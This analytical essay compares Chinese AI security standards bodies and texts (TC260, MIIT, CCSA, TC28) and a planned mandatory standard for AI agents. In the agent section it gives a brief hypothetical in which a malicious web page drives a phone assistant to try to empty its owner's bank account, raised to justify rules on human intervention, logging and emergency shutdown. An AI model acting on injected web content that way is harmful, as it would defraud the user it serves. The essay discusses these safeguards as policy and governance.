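In the simplest account, TC260 sets a national baseline and the industry bodies add detail. Zhao Zhiguo, a former chief engineer of MIIT, proposed a similar division for AI agents, systems that plan and carry out tasks with outside tools. In *Economic Daily*'s *筑牢智能体发展安全防线* (2026), he asks for standards that cover an agent's whole life within the national standards framework, and for industry and association standards on assessing agents' security, grading their risks and keeping their use of data legal.

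The account fits agents reasonably well so far, but it fits the best-known AI security standard on each track much less well and leaves out a third committee.

### A chatbot standard and a management standard

TC260's GB/T 45654-2025 is narrower and more exact than the industry standard, YD/T 7173-2026. It covers one kind of product and specifies how many answers the provider should sample, while the industry standard covers AI systems of every kind. This is the reverse of the simple account, in which TC260's standard sets a broad baseline and the industry standard adds the detail.

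| | GB/T 45654-2025 | YD/T 7173-2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Object | Generative AI services for the public in China | AI systems throughout their life cycle |
| Duty holder | The service provider | Organizations that develop or use AI |
| Test | Samples of training data and model answers, with numerical pass marks | A risk checklist, four grades of risk, and reports on the assessment and the response |
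| Consequence | Supports the security assessment for filing with the CAC | No regulatory consequence of its own; CAICT plans trials in finance and medicine |

A bank might run a public chatbot and also use an internal model to score loan applications. TC260's generative AI baseline, GB/T 45654-2025, and the industry standard, YD/T 7173-2026, both cover the chatbot. The baseline doesn't cover the loan model, which neither generates content nor serves the public, so of the two, only the industry standard applies to it.

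For the chatbot, both tracks expect the provider to explain the model's limits and to get consent before using personal information, as TC260 had already required in TC260-003. Both also deal with discrimination, which TC260 treats as a class of harmful content and MIIT treats as a question of fairness. The bank could probably use much of the same evidence for both tracks.

Other requirements have no close match. Yicai's account of the industry standard, YD/T 7173-2026, mentions nothing like TC260's test questions on politics or its limit on unnecessary refusals. TC260-003 had no counterpart to the industry standard's independent model audits and let a provider do the whole assessment in-house. A bank could pass TC260's sampling test with a chatbot that gives 95% acceptable answers and still fall short of the industry standard because nobody there is responsible for AI risk.

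TC260 also works on the detail itself. In January 2026 its secretariat published a draft guide to the security of AI applications, *网络安全标准实践指南——人工智能应用安全指引 总则*. The drafters include two of the largest state banks, along with institutes and data centers that serve the broadcasting, transport, health, education and emergency management authorities. Sina reported that WG9 has also been preparing its security standards for six fields.

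TC260 has also started work on grading, one of the subjects that Zhao Zhiguo wanted industry standards to cover. On 15 July 2026 it released a draft national standard for classifying and grading the security of AI applications, according to China Briefing (2026). In the same month, MIIT approved YD/T 7173-2026, which has four grades of risk. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) then added one appendix on grading AI risks and another on managing the risks of agents. If the draft becomes a national standard, MIIT will have to decide whether it corresponds closely enough to YD/T 7173-2026 that the industry standard must be withdrawn.

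### The closest duplicate

SAMR and SAC's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Capability Assessment* (2025), or GB/T 46347-2025, is closer to YD/T 7173-2026 than anything TC260 has written. SAMR and SAC issued it on 5 October 2025, and it took effect the same day. The preface names only TC28, the national information technology committee, as the responsible body, but TC28's AI subcommittee, SC42, probably did the work.

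Both standards deal with an organization's ability to manage AI risks. GB/T 46347-2025 builds on a general national standard on risk management and draws on ISO/IEC 23894, the international guidance on AI risk. It also considers the risks in TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework. Assessors look at how the organization plans its risk management, communicates about risks, assesses, handles and monitors them, and reviews the results. They then assign a capability level, and an appendix suggests how to weight the parts.

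The two standards differ mainly in what they grade. Suppose a hospital uses AI to read scans. Under YD/T 7173-2026, the department that runs the system would grade particular risks, such as a leak of patient records. Under GB/T 46347-2025, an assessor would grade the hospital on how well it finds and handles such risks.

The national standard sets requirements for the organization, and the industry standard also covers its structure and procedures, so a hospital that adopted both would document much of the same work twice. In principle, the two could still work together, with one guiding the hospital and the other its assessor.

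These two standards are hard to reconcile with the rule that ministries write industry standards only where no recommended national standard exists. MIIT approved its standard about nine months after GB/T 46347-2025 took effect. The ministry may have started the project before the national standard existed, or it may have treated requirements for managing risks and a method for assessing that management as separate subjects. The second argument would be fairly weak because the two texts share so much.

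Institutes belonging to MIIT helped draft both standards, so this overlap isn't a contest between the CAC and MIIT. CESI is listed first among the organizations that drafted the national standard, and its deputy head, Fan Kefeng, is listed first among the individuals. CAICT, the other MIIT institute, led the industry standard.

### The mandatory standard for agents

The CAC's proposal for a mandatory standard on agents came before WG9 in spring 2026, with the state-owned operator China Mobile leading the drafting. The proposal covered agents on phones, computers and wearables or in the cloud, provided they could call on system or local tools to carry out a user's request. SESEC lists its main subjects:

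- identifying the agent and controlling its permissions and use of tools;
- limiting the data it collects;
- having a person step in before high-risk operations;
- protecting inputs and outputs, keeping logs and monitoring the agent;
- blocking abnormal behavior and shutting the agent down in an emergency.

Manufacturers, developers and operators would all have duties. For example, if a malicious web page caused a phone assistant to try to empty its owner's bank account, a rule on human intervention could require the assistant to stop and ask the owner first.

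Participants objected to making the standard mandatory. They argued that nobody had clearly defined an "intelligent agent", that the technology was immature and that binding rules introduced too early might hold back innovation.

In May, the CAC, MIIT and the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the state planning agency, issued joint opinions on agents. Zhao Jingwu (2026), in *合理配置智能体应用中网络安全保护义务*, an article for *Legal Daily*, quotes their definition of an agent as an intelligent system able to perceive, remember, decide, interact and act autonomously. The definition helps, but it doesn't settle how much autonomy a system needs to count as an agent. A chatbot that remembers its user and can search the web has some of each ability, and its developer would still want to know whether the mandatory rules apply.

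The worry about immaturity is harder to answer. Zhao Jingwu agrees that the technology, business models and division of labor between companies are still unsettled. But he also points out that agents can search for weaknesses and write phishing emails without tiring, while defenders still depend on people. This supports setting some minimum rules soon. Requiring logs and a way to shut an agent down would probably stay useful longer than prescribing a particular design.

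SAC approved the project in a notice dated 27 June 2026, *国家标准委关于下达《智能体应用安全基本要求》等29项强制性国家标准计划和相关标准外文版计划的通知* (2026). The notice lists the agent standard first among 29 mandatory projects, under plan number 20263116-Q-252. It names the CAC as the responsible department, assigns the work to TC260 and allows 18 months, which would put the finished text in late December 2027. SAC also ordered an English version.

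MIIT is responsible for 21 of the other 28 projects, mostly safety rules for woodworking machines, farm equipment and other machinery. So the ministry regularly sponsors mandatory standards, but the CAC has that role for agents.

The industry track still contributed to the national standard. *People's Posts and Telecommunications News*, a trade newspaper, reported in *全球首部智能体安全强制性国家标准正式立项* (2026) that China Mobile had built on earlier research in TC260, MIIT/TC1, CCSA and the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency for telecoms. In this case, industry bodies helped shape the national baseline as well as adding detail to it. The newspaper describes the standard as focused on products and services for the public, so an agent a company builds only for its own staff may fall outside it.

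Three organizations lead the drafting: the operator China Mobile, the MIIT institute CESI, and CNCERT, the national computer emergency response center under the CAC. MIIT and the CAC are therefore both represented, though CAICT, the institute at the center of the industry track, isn't among the three. All three had also helped draft TC260-003.

Meanwhile, both tracks have continued to write other texts on agents:

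| Text | Who is behind it | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| Basic security requirements for agent applications (mandatory) | CAC, through TC260 | SAC approved the project in June 2026 |
| Security of data processing by agents | TC260's data security group | Proposal in spring 2026 |
| How agents interact with each other and with outside tools | TC260 | Draft guide in July 2026 |
| Security of AI terminals, including agents | CAICT, in CCSA's TC11 | Comment stage in April 2026 |
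| Agent interfaces; security of the Model Context Protocol | MIIT | Planned industry standards in autumn 2026 |

TC260's guide on interaction, described in MLex's *China advances AI-agent governance with draft security guide, mandatory standard*, is the closest match for MIIT's plans. DoNews's *AI智能体标准立项，安全治理从模型走向接口协议* (2026) reports that MIIT included security requirements for the Model Context Protocol in its seventh batch of proposed industry standards for 2026. The protocol is a common way to connect AI models to outside tools and data. MIIT could reasonably argue that one protocol is a narrower subject than agents in general, but a developer will still have to check each connection to an outside tool against TC260's guide, MIIT's protocol standard and, later, the mandatory rules.

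TC260's proposal on agent data is detailed too. It would require an agent's authorization to be checked each time the agent retrieves data, calls a tool or writes to long-term memory. It would also require two people to verify some high-risk operations in critical infrastructure and government work. Under the simple account, requirements this specific would come from the industry bodies.

The overlap on phones may grow. Zhao Jingwu reports that the Party's cyberspace commission, whose office is the CAC, has issued a new national plan for information technology that calls for better assessment and filing of AI agents, on-device models and human-like services. If the CAC extends filing to models on phones, phone makers will need an assessment that it accepts. A voluntary CCSA standard on AI terminals could then either help them prepare for that assessment or add a second set of paperwork.

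### One plan, few assignments

The broadest attempt to coordinate the tracks is MIIT's *Guidelines for the Construction of a Comprehensive Standardization System* (June 2024), which the ministry issued with the CAC, NDRC and SAC. The guidelines divide AI standards into seven groups and call for more than 50 new national and industry standards by 2026, without separate targets for the two types.

The group for safety and governance has two main branches. The safety branch covers data, algorithms, models, testing, content labels and product security. The governance branch covers reliability, traceability, fairness, explainability and ethics. TC260 and MIIT do not divide their work with safety for one and governance for the other. YD/T 7173-2026 covers reliability and fairness from the governance branch and content labels from the safety branch, and TC260's list of risks includes discrimination.

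The guidelines don't assign either branch, or any other subject, to a particular committee. They call for standards bodies to cooperate across industries and for more and better technical organizations for AI. MIIT founded its own committee six months later. A shared list like this helps reveal gaps but is less useful for preventing duplication, because two committees can both point to "safety testing" and start work.

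SAC has more direct control over national standards, and its June notice told the recipients to coordinate with the parties concerned and consult widely. This gives CCSA and MIIT/TC1 a chance to comment on the agent standard, although SAC named neither of them. SAC has no similar control over MIIT's industry projects before publication.

Neither the guidelines nor the notice mentions a formal liaison between CCSA and TC260, and there is no clear evidence of one elsewhere. The two may have an unpublicized arrangement. The ITU, by comparison, publishes such links. Its entry for *Security evaluation methods for Artificial Intelligence agent* lists the project's liaisons with outside bodies, including ISO/IEC and the European standards organizations.

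Much of the coordination seems to depend instead on organizations that take part in several committees. TC260-003 names 35 drafting organizations, including CESI, CNCERT, China Mobile, China Unicom, Huawei Cloud, Alibaba Cloud and Ant Group, but not CAICT. Yicai doesn't name CAICT's 22 partners on YD/T 7173-2026, so a full comparison isn't possible. A partial comparison is possible with the companies that commented on CCSA's AI terminal draft, which include Ant and Douyin. Douyin's parent company, ByteDance, also took part in TC260's January guide through its cloud business, Volcano Engine.

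The overlap is larger between the two national committees, TC260 and TC28. At least seven organizations helped write both TC260-003 and TC28's GB/T 46347-2025, including CESI, the AI companies SenseTime and iFlytek, and the software institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. One person, Wu Nianjing, is listed as a drafter of both.

Shared members can warn a committee that another body has already covered a subject, but they may not want to. A company that has helped shape a standard in one committee has little reason to object when another adopts similar rules, and an institute that tests products may gain from having a standard of its own. Drafter lists don't show who wrote which clause, or whether a large company sent the same team to both committees.

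CAICT and China Mobile work together at the ITU, where they join China Telecom and vivo in supporting a project on evaluating the security of agents. The ITU expects to finish the project's report in December 2027, the same month the mandatory agent standard is due.

### Support or competition

In *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?*, Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy, gives the clearest account of cooperation. He calls the CAC "The Regulator" and MIIT "Tech Support". MIIT co-signs the CAC's AI regulations, and its institutes and industry standards bodies do much of the technical work behind them. Sheehan describes NDRC as the coordinator of AI policy across ministries, a role the leadership has never made public. He doesn't know how the coordination works or how effective it is.

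This explains CESI's work for TC260 very well, but YD/T 7173-2026 less well, because that standard is meant to help industry manage its own risks and doesn't carry out a particular CAC regulation. Sheehan's account also suggests why overlaps have increased. The CAC concentrated on political content for most of the past five years, but over roughly the last two it has turned to psychological harm, AI-enabled cyberattacks and agents, which are closer to the technical and industrial risks that MIIT also wants to cover.

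Sheehan warns that bureaucratic turf wars are very hard for outsiders to understand, and he calls parts of his account informed speculation. He was told that several parts of the bureaucracy competed in 2024 to own a Chinese AI safety institute. The government eventually created an association of existing organizations, including CAICT and the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, whose director now chairs TC260's WG9. Sheehan's article is a guide to possible partners for American officials and doesn't discuss CCSA.

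SESEC expects more friction between two other committees, MIIT/TC1 and SC42. After MIIT/TC1's meeting in December 2025, it saw potential for "increasingly dynamic interaction—and possibly competition" between them. SC42, the older committee, had more than 80 national and industry standards and considerable influence in the international committee on AI. MIIT/TC1 was new but growing fast, and had international ambitions of its own.

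SESEC made this forecast about AI standards in general and gave no example of an actual dispute. MIIT's approval of YD/T 7173-2026 seven months later offers some support, since the standard covers almost the same topics as GB/T 46347-2025 from TC28. But poor communication can produce two similar standards as easily as rivalry can. Neither Sheehan nor SESEC examines CCSA and TC260 as a pair, so the case for rivalry between them rests mainly on overlapping texts, with no public record of a dispute.
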